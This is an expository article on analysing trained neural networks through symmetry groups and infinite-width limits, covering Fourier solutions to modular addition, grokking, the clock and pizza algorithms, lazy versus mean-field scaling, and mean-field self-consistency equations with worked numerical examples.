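# Using symmetries and infinite-width limits to analyse trained neural networks

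## Networks, symmetry groups and the modular addition task

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training program sets the weights by gradient descent. It runs the network on examples, measures the errors with a loss function, and changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After many thousands of these steps, the network may do its task without a mistake, but it has too many weights for anyone to work out its method by reading them one by one.

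Two techniques from mathematics and physics make some trained networks easier to analyse. One is to look for a symmetry in the data or the architecture, because a symmetry splits a large problem into small independent ones. The other is to treat the layers as infinitely wide, so that an average replaces a long sum over individual neurons. Much of the work with both techniques studies modular addition, which is adding two numbers on a clock face.

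### Weights, neurons and activations

The simplest network on which both devices work has one hidden layer:

f(x) = Σ a_i φ(w_i·x), with the sum running over i = 1, …, N

Here x is the input, a list of numbers, and neuron i has a list of input weights w_i of the same length. The neuron multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products to get the dot product w_i·x, and then applies a fixed nonlinear function φ. The result is the neuron's activation on that input. φ is usually the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, but theorists often prefer the square, φ(z) = z², for calculations on paper. The output weight a_i sets how much the activation adds to the output. The N neurons together form the hidden layer, and N is its width. When the network has to choose among several answers, each a_i is a list with one number per answer, and f(x)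 is a list of scores, called logits. The network predicts the answer with the largest logit.

Transformers, the networks behind language models, contain the same kind of hidden layer. An attention step before this layer moves information between the positions of a sequence. An embedding matrix turns each input symbol into a list of numbers, and an unembedding matrix turns the last list into logits.

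Interpretability researchers want a short description of what the weights compute. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) describe the work as taking the network apart, forming a hypothesis about the role of each part, and testing it. They count a mechanism as understood when knowledge of it lets someone predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or reach some other practical goal with the network. The nonlinear function φ is the main obstacle to a short description. In a purely linear network, ten m × m matrices can be multiplied into one, which has only m² entries to describe. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out that the matrices can't be combined this way when there is a ReLU between them, so the description has to cover all 10m² entries.

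### Symmetry groups and irreps

A symmetry group is a set of transformations that leave something unchanged. The set must contain the inverse of each transformation and the result of carrying out any two in succession. For example, the twelve rotations of a clock face by whole hours, including the rotation by zero, form the cyclic group of order 12. Rotating by ten hours and then by three has the same effect as rotating by one.

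A function is invariant under a transformation if transforming the input leaves the output unchanged, and equivariant if the output changes in a corresponding way. For example, the sum of two clock hours a and b is equivariant under moving a forward by one hour, because the sum also moves forward by one hour. The sum is invariant under moving a forward and b back by the same amount, because the two changes cancel.

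A group can also act on lists of numbers. Take a list with P entries arranged in a ring, and let the group shift every entry along by one place, two places and so on. A constant list stays constant. A wave cos(ks), where s is the position and k is a whole number times 2π/P, turns into a mixture of cos(ks) and sin(ks) with the same k, and never into a wave of another frequency. The shifts therefore split the space of all lists into small blocks, and no shift leads out of a block. An irrep, short for irreducible representation, is a block that cannot split any further, together with the way the group acts on it. For cyclic shifts the irreps are the Fourier modes, the waves that fit into the ring a whole number of times. (Over the complex numbers each cosine–sine pair splits once more, into two waves that a shift only multiplies by a number.)

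This pays off with matrices. Suppose a matrix M stays the same when its rows and columns both shift by one place. Its entries can then depend only on the difference between row and column: M_rs = g(r−s), with the difference taken around the ring. Such a matrix is circulant, and, as *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) notes, a matrix has this form exactly when it commutes with the shift, meaning that the order of the two operations makes no difference. A table of how similar a layer's activations are on each pair of inputs (a kernel) can have this form. Similarity does not depend on order, so g(d) = g(−d). Now apply M to a cosine wave:

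Σ_s g(r−s) cos(ks) = Σ_d g(d) cos(kr − kd) = cos(kr) · Σ_d g(d) cos(kd)

The first step renames r−s as d. The second expands the cosine of a difference, and the sine terms for d and −d cancel. The result is the original wave multiplied by λ(k) = Σ_d g(d) cos(kd), so the wave is an eigenvector of M with eigenvalue λ(k). The same calculation with sin(ks) gives the same λ(k). M is therefore diagonal in the basis of Fourier modes. For P = 113, the matrix has 12,769 entries, but 57 numbers are enough to specify it.

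For example, the matrix with rows (2,1,0,1), (1,2,1,0), (0,1,2,1) and (1,0,1,2) is circulant with P = 4, and λ(k) = 2 + cos(k) + cos(3k).

| Fourier mode | As a list | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| constant, k = 0 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 |
| cosine, k = π/2 | (1, 0, −1, 0) | 2 |
| alternating, k = π | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 |
| sine, k = π/2 | (0, 1, 0, −1) | 2 |

The two eigenvalues are equal because of the symmetry. Shifting (1, 0, −1, 0) by one place gives (0, 1, 0, −1), and since M commutes with the shift, it multiplies both lists by the same factor. Any other first row of the form (p, q, r, q) gives the eigenvalues p + 2q + r, p − r, p − 2q + r and p − r. Changing p, q and r changes these values, but the pair stays equal as long as the symmetry holds. This is why the cosine and sine of a frequency tend to appear together in networks. Circles tend to appear with them, because a cosine and a sine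 are the two coordinates of a point on a circle.

The choice of group affects how simple a trained network's solution looks. For multiplication modulo a prime, earlier analyses found all Fourier frequencies active at once, which *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes to their use of the waves for addition. The waves for multiplication are defined over exponents. Modulo 5, for example, the powers of 2 run 1, 2, 4, 3 and then return to 1, so multiplying by 2 moves each number one place along this sequence. Multiplying 3 by 4 means adding their exponents, 3 and 2. The powers repeat every four steps, so the sum 5 is equivalent to exponent 1, which gives 2, the remainder when 12 is divided by 5. With waves over the exponents, the transformer's embedding had only a few active frequencies, and its neurons grouped cleanly by frequency.

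### Many neurons as a distribution

If we scale the sum in f(x) as an average, (1/N) Σ a_i φ(w_i·x), and let the width N grow, each neuron's contribution becomes negligible and the average approaches an integral, ∫ a φ(w·x) dρ(a, w), where ρ is the probability distribution of the neurons' weights. We can then study how the neurons are distributed instead of what each one does, and a distribution may have a short formula even when a list of 512 neurons has none. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, compare this step to the ideal gas law, which physicists derive for infinitely many particles but which still describes real volumes of gas. How the weights scale with N determines whether the neurons barely change in training (the lazy limit) or adapt to the data (the mean-field limit).

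### Modular addition and grokking

Modular addition is the task of computing a + b and keeping the remainder after division by P. The inputs a and b and the answer c are whole numbers from 0 to P − 1. On a clock, for example, P = 12 and 10 + 3 gives 1. The network receives each input as a "one-hot" list of P entries, all 0 except for a 1 in the position of a or b. This encoding represents the P possible values as unrelated symbols, so the network has to learn that they form a ring.

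If x is the sum of the two one-hot lists, then w_i·x is the sum of entries a and b of w_i, so a neuron's input weights can be plotted as a function on the clock face. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) plots them for a two-layer ReLU network with P = 23 and 512 neurons. Each neuron's input weights traced a cosine wave of a single frequency, and its output weights traced a wave of the same frequency. Together, the neurons covered all 11 frequencies that exist for P = 23. Training had produced the irreps of the cyclic group without anyone building them in. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) stresses that the ability of Fourier modes to represent modular addition does not explain why training should find them, and researchers are still working on that question.

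The task became popular because of grokking, an abrupt rise in accuracy on unseen examples long after the network has fitted the training examples. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported the effect in 2022. In a typical case, described in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 hidden neurons on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for P = 113. Accuracy on the training pairs soon reached 100%, but accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until around 10,000 passes through the training data, then climbed to nearly 100%. These networks grokked only with weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero, or another form of regularisation. With enough training data, they generalised without the delay.

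### The clock

Nanda and colleagues went on to work out what their network had learned, and theirs was the first detailed account of a modular addition network. The algorithm, which later authors named the clock, runs as follows. The embedding places a and b on a circle, at the angles ka and kb, by storing the cosine and sine of each. The middle layers add the angles with the school identities, for instance cos(k(a+b)) = cos(ka)cos(kb) − sin(ka)sin(kb). The output matrices then turn the result back by kc for every candidate answer c, which gives logits proportional to

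cos(k(a+b−c))

This is largest, namely 1, when c is the right answer.

On a twelve-hour clock, where one hour is 30°, the angles for 10 and 3 are 300° and 90°. Their sum is 390°, or 30° after a full turn, which corresponds to the answer 1. The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours 0 and 2 score almost as much, cos(30°) ≈ 0.87. A second frequency, at which one hour is 150°, helps to separate them. At this frequency, 10 lies at 1500° (60° after four full turns) and 3 at 450° (90° after one), so their sum is 150°, which again corresponds to 1, but the two neighbours now score −0.87. When both sets of scores are added, the right answer has 2, its neighbours have 0, and the best wrong answers, 11 and 3, have 1. Extra frequencies are needed far more for P = 113, where the runner-up reaches 99.8% of the top score with one frequency. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering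 a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, later proved that a number of randomly chosen frequencies proportional to the logarithm of P is enough, with high probability, to keep all wrong answers clearly below the right one.

The network of Nanda and colleagues used five of the 56 possible frequencies. These key frequencies were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 turns around the ring. A weighted sum of five terms cos(k(a+b−c)) accounted for 95% of the variance in all 1.4 million logits. Interventions give better evidence, since a good fit alone could hide a different mechanism. When the researchers removed any one key frequency from the logits, the loss rose significantly. When they removed everything except the key frequencies, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest of the network's computation was making its predictions worse overall.

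Knowing the algorithm also let them study the sudden jump in accuracy. Throughout training, they measured how well the network would do with only its key frequencies and how well it would do without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs and the key frequencies played no part. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the clock gradually formed, but test accuracy did not visibly change. The jump came afterwards, as weight decay removed the memorised answers. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) extends this work to ReLU networks without attention, trained on data with many wrong labels. These networks scored 0.40% accuracy, but idealised networks built from the phase angles in the trained networks' weights (the shifts of their waves) scored 95.8%.

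### The pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave a second account in the same year, in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They trained transformers with P = 59 and held attention constant, so that the networks could only add the two embeddings before the hidden layer. The networks still reached full accuracy, even though addition does not supply the products, such as cos(ka)cos(kb), that the clock needs.

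Averaging two points on a circle gives the midpoint between them, which lies inside the circle. Its first coordinate is

(cos(ka) + cos(kb))/2 = cos(k(a−b)/2) · cos(k(a+b)/2)

and the second is the same with a sine in the last factor. The midpoint thus lies in the direction k(a+b)/2, half the angle that the network needs, at a distance |cos(k(a−b)/2)| from the centre. (If the cosine is negative, the midpoint lies on the opposite side.) All pairs with the same sum fall on one line through the centre, and the regions around these lines look like slices of a pizza. The hidden layer has to double the angle, which also makes the two opposite slices agree. The resulting logits are

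|cos(k(a−b)/2)| · cos(k(a+b−c))

that is, the clock's logits with an extra factor that depends on how far apart a and b are. On the twelve-hour clock:

| Sum | Angles | Direction of midpoint | Distance from centre | Direction doubled | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 6 | 210°, 180° | 195° | 0.97 | 390° = 30° | 1 |
| 10 + 3 | 300°, 90° | 15° | 0.26 | 30° | 1 |
| 10 + 4 | 300°, 120° | none | 0 | none | cannot tell (2) |
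| 9 + 3 | 270°, 90° | none | 0 | none | cannot tell (0) |

The method fails on numbers opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is the centre whatever their sum. With an odd P such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. Zhong and colleagues found this weakness when they cut a constant-attention network down to a single circle. Its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and the errors occurred at particular values of a − b. The complete network had several circles with different frequencies, so a pair nearly opposite on one circle was closer together on another. After they isolated a circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits and the clock formula about 75%.

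They then varied the strength of attention between constant and normal. Weak attention mostly gave pizzas and strong attention mostly gave clocks, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed stronger attention to produce a clock, and at a width of 1,024 they obtained a pizza even with normal attention, after several tries. These results cover only networks whose embeddings form circles. Of the one-layer transformers that had learned the task perfectly, 34% were circular by their criterion, and with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. In the rest, the embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, which they left for later study.

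The clock and the pizza may not really be two different algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded one trained network of each kind from Zhong and colleagues' collection and examined the values that enter the hidden layer's ReLU. In both networks, the neurons of a given frequency produced the flat disc of midpoints characteristic of the pizza. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. Their evidence about the hidden layer's inputs is strong, since it rests on a proof about the possible shapes and on many trained networks. However, it does not remove the difference that Zhong and colleagues measured in the logits, which depended heavily on a − b in one network but not in the other.

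### The layer that stayed closed

Both 2023 papers left a gap in explaining the hidden layer. Nanda and colleagues knew the layer's inputs and showed that cos(k(a+b)) and sin(k(a+b)) could be read out of it, with over 90% of the variance explained. They did not show how several dozen ReLU neurons combine to produce a cosine of the sum when none of them computes a clean one alone.

Zhong and colleagues came closer. They noted that |cos(t)| − |sin(t)| is roughly cos(2t), so absolute values can double an angle, and that two ReLUs can form an absolute value. But the trained networks used something more complicated than this two-term formula. For one circle in one network, they listed the weights of all 44 neurons, summed the neurons' contributions numerically, and found a curve very close to 8cos(2t + 2), which has the doubled angle and a constant shift. This confirms what the neurons do together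 but does not explain why these 44 sets of weights should produce that curve, or whether another 44 would. A list of every weight is also no shorter than the layer itself. Yip and colleagues therefore considered the layer a black box in both accounts, and in 2024 they explained it by treating the sum over neurons as an approximate integral.

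## Ways of taking the width to infinity

As the width N of a network grows, something in the output layer has to shrink, or the sum over neurons would grow without bound. Theorists have tried different rates of shrinking, and the resulting infinite-width limits do not learn in the same way. For a network with one hidden layer, a single exponent γ distinguishes them:

f(x) = N^(−γ) Σ a_i φ(w_i·x), with the sum running over i = 1, …, N

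The factor N^(−γ) is part of the output layer, or readout. Training starts from random a_i and w_i, and the typical size of a term a_i φ(w_i·x) does not depend on N. The two standard choices are γ = 1/2, which gives a factor of 1/√N, and γ = 1, which gives 1/N and makes the output an average over the neurons.

### How far one neuron has to move

Before training, the terms a_i φ(w_i·x) have random signs and mostly cancel. A sum of N such terms typically has size √N rather than N, so the initial output is about N^(1/2−γ). Training does better than chance, because it can change all the terms in the direction that reduces the error. If each term changes by δ in that direction, the output changes by N·N^(−γ)·δ. To change the output by 1, each term therefore has to change by

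δ = N^(γ−1)

For 10,000 neurons whose terms start out with a size of about 1, this gives the following rough figures:

| γ | Readout factor | Initial output | Change needed in each term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 3/4 | 1/1,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1/10,000 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 5/4 | 1/100,000 | 0.001 | 10 |

With the 1/√N readout, a change of one hundredth per neuron is enough, and in a wider network each neuron has to change even less. With the 1/N readout, each term has to change by about its own initial size, however wide the network is. Gradient descent spreads this change over a_i and w_i, so the hidden neuron changes too. The readout factor also shrinks the gradient that reaches each hidden neuron, so the learning rate has to suit the scaling. For the 1/N readout, it has to grow in proportion to N.

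*Lecture Notes on Infinite-Width Limits of Neural Networks* (Pehlevan and Bordelon, 2023) derives the same threshold for networks of any depth. The derivation requires that the inputs to the hidden neurons neither vanish nor diverge at the start of training, and that the predictions change at a finite rate. These conditions do not determine γ. Under them, the inputs to the hidden neurons change at a rate proportional to N^(γ−1), which goes to zero as the width N grows if γ is below 1 and stays finite if γ = 1.

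The scale of the output also matters in finite networks. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment by Chizat and colleagues in which a network with 200 hidden neurons learns to imitate one with three, and multiplied the average over the neurons by a constant. With a constant of 30, the loss fell while the hidden weights barely moved, but with 0.1, the weights grew and gathered around the directions of the smaller network's three neurons.

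### One scale for the limits

The 1/√N readout gives the lazy limit, in which the network acts as a kernel method whose kernel, a measure of similarity between inputs, is fixed. The 1/N readout gives the mean-field limit, in which the hidden neurons adapt. Feature learning is a change in the hidden layers caused by the training labels.

Values of γ between 1/2 and 1 still give lazy training. *Towards a General Theory of Infinite-Width Limits of Neural Classifiers* (2020) finds that these networks start with an output of zero, unlike those with γ = 1/2, but that a fixed kernel still drives their training. Besides the exponent of the readout, one can also choose how the initial weights of each layer scale with N. *Phase diagram for two-layer ReLU neural networks at infinite-width limit* (2020) includes these choices in a phase diagram, in which the two standard scalings are points.

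Scalings with γ > 1 are richer still. *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (Vaintrob and Hänni, 2026) describes the full range of γ using the eigenvectors of a hidden layer's kernel, treated as directions along which the layer can vary. When γ < 1, every direction keeps the random behaviour it had before training. At γ = 1, a few directions with large eigenvalues adapt to the data, while the many others stay random. When γ > 1, the random part becomes too small to affect the output at the required accuracy, and only the adapted directions remain.

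These limits hold the number of training examples fixed while the width grows, but the two can also grow together. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) presents an approximate theory for this case and compares it with sampled networks of several architectures. The theory predicts the networks' errors well, particularly when there are no more examples than neurons per layer. When both grow, the learning regime depends on the ratio of examples to neurons as well as on the choice between lazy and rich scaling.

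### Why the hidden kernel freezes

The kernel of the hidden layer is an average over its neurons:

K(x, x′) = (1/N) Σ φ(w_i·x) φ(w_i·x′)

With the 1/√N readout, training changes each activation by about 1/√N. The sign of each change depends on the sign of the neuron's output weight a_i, which is random. The kernel is an average over neurons, so these changes mostly cancel and it moves by only about 1/N. The output still changes by a finite amount because it multiplies each activation by a_i, which gives the N small changes the same sign, so they add up. At infinite width, the kernel doesn't change during training. It also doesn't depend on which random weights the network started from, since an average over infinitely many independent neurons always has the same value.

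Two versions of the lazy limit use this in different ways. The first starts from the outputs of random networks. On any set of inputs, these outputs are sums of many independent terms, so by the central limit theorem they follow a joint Gaussian distribution with covariance K. A random function of this kind is a Gaussian process, so the limit is called the neural network Gaussian process, or NNGP. To learn from data, we average the random functions that agree with the training labels up to some noise.

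The second version follows gradient descent. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, review how it replaces the network with a linear approximation around its initial weights θ₀. A step that improves the prediction for x′ then changes the prediction for x in proportion to

Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

where the gradients are taken with respect to all the weights at θ₀. This function is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. It stays constant throughout training, because the weights hardly leave the region where the linear approximation is good.

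In both versions, learning turns into regression with a fixed kernel. The prediction for a new input is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training inputs, and the labels affect only the weights in this sum. If the training labels form a list y and the noise has variance σ², the NNGP's average predictions on the training inputs are

f̄ = K(K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

where K is the table of similarities and I is the identity matrix. This is kernel ridge regression, a method that statisticians understood long before the current networks existed. The lazy limit is popular with theorists for this reason, and it describes some real training well. Simon and colleagues mention recent evidence that language models are close to it during fine-tuning.

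### Why parities are hard for a fixed kernel

A fixed kernel has fixed preferences among functions. Ringel (2025), in *Field theory approach to DNNs, a potential common language*, breaks the target up into eigenfunctions of the kernel, as Fourier modes break up a function on a ring. When the noise is large compared with the remaining errors, n training examples recover, on average, the fraction

λ / (λ + σ²/n)

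of a component with eigenvalue λ. To learn half of the component, the network needs n = σ²/λ examples. Turning off the noise removes less of this cost than the formula suggests, because all the components that are too small to learn act as extra noise.

A parity is a product of k entries chosen from an input of d entries, each of which is 1 or −1. The product is 1 if the number of −1s among the chosen entries is even, and −1 if it is odd. The random initial weights have the same distribution after any sign flip or exchange of the input entries, so the kernel has both symmetries. The sign flips make every parity an eigenfunction. The exchanges give all parities of k entries the same eigenvalue, just as shifts gave a cosine and a sine the same eigenvalue on the ring. The eigenvalues are never negative, and we can scale the kernel so that they sum to 1. For d = 35 and k = 4, there are 52,360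 parities, so their shared eigenvalue is at most 1/52,360.

If k stays fixed, the number of parities grows like a power of d. If k grows with d, for example as d/2, the number of parities grows faster than any power of d (with k = 50 and d = 100, there are about 10²⁹), and so does the number of examples that a fixed kernel needs. Computer scientists call such growth super-polynomial. Small networks can compute the same parities, so the difficulty lies in the kernel.

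*Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) gives a related example in which a network does worse when it is widened with the lazy scaling. A network with one neuron can learn a certain target from about d log d examples, but the linearised version of a very wide network cannot learn it from any number of examples polynomial in d. This does not show that width itself does harm, because a different scaling gives a different limit.

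Feature learning can reduce the number of examples needed. Ringel considers a target equal to w*·x plus a small multiple of its cube, so it depends on the input x only along the direction w*. A fixed kernel learns the linear and cubic parts separately and needs about d³ examples for the cubic part. A network with adaptable neurons can find w* from the linear part and align its neurons with it. It then has to learn a cubic function of the single variable w*·x instead of all d input coordinates.

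### The mean-field equations

The equations of the mean-field limit are simplest under Bayesian training, which draws the weights from a probability distribution instead of stopping at one set of weights. In practice, researchers run gradient descent with weight decay, add Gaussian noise to every step, and wait until the distribution of the weights settles. The probability of a set of weights is then proportional to a Gaussian prior, which favours small weights, multiplied by exp(−E/2σ²), where E is the sum of the squared errors on the training examples and σ² depends on the noise.

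Squaring the errors creates a term for every pair of neurons, so the probability of one neuron's weights depends on the weights of all the others. The mean-field approach replaces this influence with its average, so that the probability depends on the other neurons only through the mean output f̄ that they produce together. When there are many neurons, a single neuron's contribution to f̄ is negligible.

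Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, state the resulting equations for networks with one hidden layer. They put the scaling into the weights themselves, so f(x) = Σ a_i φ(w_i·x), and each a_i has prior variance σ_a²/N. Suppose for the moment that we know the mean prediction f̄. For each training example x_μ, the remaining error in units of the noise is

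t(x_μ) = (y_μ − f̄(x_μ)) / σ²

This determines how likely a neuron is to have the input weights w. The probability is proportional to exp(−S(w)), where S is the neuron's action:

S(w) = |w|²/(2σ_w²) − (σ_a²/2N) · [Σ_μ t(x_μ) φ(w·x_μ)]²

with σ_w² for the prior variance of each input weight. The first term comes from weight decay and makes large weights unlikely. The sum in square brackets measures the overlap between the neuron's activations and the remaining error, and a large overlap lowers the action and makes the neuron more likely. The overlap appears squared because the output weight can have either sign. If J stands for the overlap, each value a of the output weight contributes a factor exp(aJ), and averaging this factor over the Gaussian prior of a gives exp(σ_a²J²/2N).

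The neurons together produce a kernel, which is an average over the distribution that we have just found:

Q(x, x′) = σ_a² ⟨φ(w·x) φ(w·x′)⟩

Now we can compute the mean prediction. For a neuron with input weights w, the average output weight is σ_a²J/N. If we multiply this by the neuron's activation on x, average over w and add up all N neurons, we get

f̄(x) = Σ_μ Q(x, x_μ) t(x_μ)

Inserting the definition of t and solving for the predictions on the training inputs gives

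f̄ = Q(Q + σ²I)⁻¹ y

This has the same form as the regression formula of the lazy limit, but Q depends on the labels because it averages over neurons shaped by the error t. The self-consistency equation requires the mean prediction to equal the f̄ we assumed at the start. In practice, one can solve it by guessing f̄, computing t, S, Q and a new f̄, and repeating until the values stop changing.

The scaling determines whether the data affect S. In the lazy limit, σ_a² and σ² stay fixed as N grows. The factor 1/N then removes the second term, so each neuron returns to its prior and Q becomes fixed. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (Göring, Nam et al., 2025) proves this for the 1/√N readout. In the mean-field limit, σ_a² shrinks like 1/N, which is equivalent to using the 1/N readout. The noise σ² must also shrink like 1/N, or the prior would outweigh the data. This makes t grow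 with N, which keeps the second term finite.

A tiny example can be solved by hand. Take a single training example with x = 1 and y = 1, neurons without a nonlinearity, φ(z) = z, a prior variance of 1 for w, and σ_a² = σ² = 1/N. Write e for the plain error 1 − f̄. The action becomes w²/2 − e²w²/2, so w is Gaussian with variance v = 1/(1 − e²), and the formula for the mean prediction becomes f̄ = v/(v + 1). The width has dropped out. Starting from the prior, the loop gives:

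| Round | Variance of w | Mean prediction | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1.333 | 0.571 | 0.429 |
| 3 | 1.225 | 0.551 | 0.449 |
| 4 | 1.253 | 0.556 | 0.444 |
| Final value | 1.247 | 0.555 | 0.445 |

A large error makes the neurons' weights larger, which reduces the error and so weakens its effect on the weights. The weights and the error settle where these two effects balance. With the lazy scaling, σ_a² = σ² = 1, a network of 100 neurons has a variance of only 1.0025 and a prediction of 0.501, and at infinite width both take the values in the first row.

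In this example the distribution only widens. With a nonlinear φ, the action can have several separate minima, and the neurons divide into groups around them. Rubin and colleagues use this to solve modular addition.

### How independent neurons cooperate

Once f̄ and Q have settled, each neuron's weights are drawn independently from exp(−S). The neurons are independent only given f̄ and Q, which they share and which contain what the whole population has learned. The mean-field limit can therefore also cover tasks that no neuron can do alone.

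Vaintrob and Greenspan, in *Mean field sequence*, compare a neuron to a neighbourhood bakery. The economy affects whether the bakery stays open, but closing this one bakery does not noticeably change the economy, even though the economy consists of businesses like it. Neurons similarly coordinate through the error t. In a network for modular addition, for example, neurons of one frequency remove part of the error. As they remove more of it, the error pushes neurons less strongly toward that frequency, while the parts that other frequencies could remove still push neurons toward those frequencies. The result can be a distribution with many groups of neurons, each with its own role. A neuron drawn at random from this distribution gets its role from the draw, and with enough neurons every role is filled in the right proportion.

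Göring and colleagues trained ReLU networks with 512 hidden neurons on a parity of four entries out of 35. They tracked the share of the target parity in the network's average output as an order parameter, a single number that summarises the state of a large system. In the trained networks, this share stayed at zero up to a critical number of training examples and then rose abruptly. Their mean-field theory reproduced this transition, whereas the fixed-kernel theory predicted a smooth rise. After the transition, however, the trained networks improved much faster than the mean-field theory predicted.

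In one trained network, only 9 of the 512 neurons correlated strongly with the target. Göring and colleagues attribute this to a feedback effect in which neurons that happen to start better aligned receive larger updates. As these neurons improve, they reduce the error that all the neurons share, and weight decay dominates in the rest. In the simple mean-field theory, all the neurons are pushed to align in the same average way, so the theory misses most of this effect.

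The corrected theory gives each input entry its own prior variance, which also has to satisfy a self-consistency equation. If the neurons use an entry, its variance grows, and larger weights on that entry are penalised less. This theory closely matched the trained networks' errors over a range of noise levels and training set sizes. Its neurons are still independent draws, so independence alone was not the problem. But the correction suits tasks in which only a few input entries matter, and the paper leaves open whether it would help where useful information is spread over many.

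### Training neurons one at a time

Vaintrob and Greenspan tested self-consistency directly. They first trained a wide network with one hidden layer on two-dimensional inputs, using unlimited data and a bounded activation function. Each hidden neuron has two input weights, so they could plot it as a point in the plane. The points formed a clover-leaf shape, whereas the Gaussian prior would have given a round cloud.

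They then took 2,048 new neurons with random initial weights and trained each one independently to fit the difference between the target and the finished network's output. When they plotted all the new neurons together, the clover leaf appeared again. They also combined the neurons into a new network, and its loss was very similar to the original's.

The small example above shows how neurons trained on a network's remaining errors can reproduce its predictions. Each neuron responds to a remaining error of 0.445, but the N responses add up to a prediction of 0.555. The trained network still has some error because weight decay limits the size of its weights. At the point of self-consistency, this error is just large enough to keep the weights from shrinking further.

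As a control, they repeated the procedure with the output of a different network, whose neurons were closer to the Gaussian distribution of the lazy limit. The new neurons did not reproduce that network's distribution, so the agreement in the first case depended on using a background that the neurons themselves would produce. This is good evidence for the mean-field description of the first network, although the comparison rests mainly on plots and the task has only two input dimensions.

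### Deeper networks and gradient descent

In a deeper network under the mean-field scaling, only the final readout has the factor 1/N, and the sums between hidden layers keep 1/√N. Before training, a neuron in the second hidden layer adds up the activations of very many neurons in the first, with random weights. Its inputs on different examples are therefore jointly Gaussian, and their covariance is the kernel of the first layer. The second layer depends on the first only through this kernel, and each later layer depends in the same way on the kernel of the layer before it.

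In the lazy limit, these kernels stay fixed during training, so one can compute them once, from the first layer to the last. In the mean-field limit, the training data change the distribution of neurons in every layer. Vaintrob and Hänni write this change as a factor exp(−g) that multiplies the prior distribution of a neuron, with a different function g for each layer. The kernel comes from the layer below, but g depends on how the layers above use the neuron's activation, so all the layers have to be solved together, and there may be more than one solution. Vaintrob and Hänni use this description to prove that, at fixed depth, the targets that the mean-field limit learns from polynomially many examples are exactly those that networks of polynomial width can compute.

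Bayesian training describes the distribution in which noisy training settles, but not the path it takes to get there. Dynamical mean-field theory follows the path. Bordelon (2026), in *Dynamical Mean Field Theory, Random Matrices and Learning in High Dimensions*, introduces it as a method for describing large random systems exactly as their size goes to infinity, with earlier uses in statistical physics and computational neuroscience. For a network with one hidden layer, Pehlevan and Bordelon write the input to a neuron on example μ at time t as

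h_μ(t) = h_μ(0) + c ∫ Σ_α Δ_α(s) g_α(s) (x_μ·x_α) ds, with s running from 0 to t

Here Δ_α(s) is the error signal from training example α at time s, and g_α(s) measures how strongly the neuron's input on that example affects the output. The product x_μ·x_α is large when the two examples are similar, so training on one example also changes the neuron's input on similar ones. The constant c contains the learning rate and a parameter for the strength of feature learning. As this parameter goes to zero, the neuron's input stays at its initial value h_μ(0), and we recover the lazy limit.

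As in the Bayesian case, the equations form a closed system. At infinite width, the errors Δ do not depend on the random initial weights, so all neurons respond to the same errors and differ only in their initial weights. Averages over the neurons give the kernels, which determine how the errors change. Here, however, the equations have to hold for the whole history of training. In deeper networks, the kernels also compare activations at two different times, because the weights between hidden layers contain the sum of all earlier updates.

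An equivalent description for one hidden layer tracks the density ρ of the neurons' weights. Each neuron moves downhill on a landscape that depends on ρ, so the landscape changes as the neurons move. Huang and Deng explain that adding Gaussian noise to this motion makes the density spread out as well as drift, as in the noisy gradient descent used in Bayesian training. They caution that this noise does not model ordinary training on small random batches, where the noise depends on the data and the current weights and is stronger in some directions than in others.

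## How symmetries of the data and the weights carry through training

The mean-field equations determine the distribution of a trained network's neurons, but this distribution can be hard to compute when each neuron has hundreds of weights. Two kinds of symmetry can make this problem smaller. A weight symmetry changes a network's weights without changing its function, as when two neurons swap places. A data symmetry changes the inputs, and sometimes the labels, without changing the task, as when we add a number to a and subtract it from b in modular addition.

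### Weight symmetries

Every network with a hidden layer has a weight symmetry, because its output is a sum over neurons and the order of the terms doesn't matter. There are more than 10¹¹⁶⁶ ways to order 512 neurons, and all of them give the same function. ReLU networks have a further symmetry. For any positive number c, φ(cz) = cφ(z), so

(a/c) · φ(cw·x) = a · φ(w·x)

A neuron can therefore have large input weights and a small output weight, or the reverse, with the same effect on the output.

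*Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) notes that if two neurons start with identical weights, gradient descent changes both in the same way, so they stay identical. This is one reason to start from random weights. Because of the rescaling symmetry, a² − |w|² keeps its initial value for every ReLU neuron when the training steps are very small. Weight decay shrinks this difference towards zero, so the input and output weights end up balanced.

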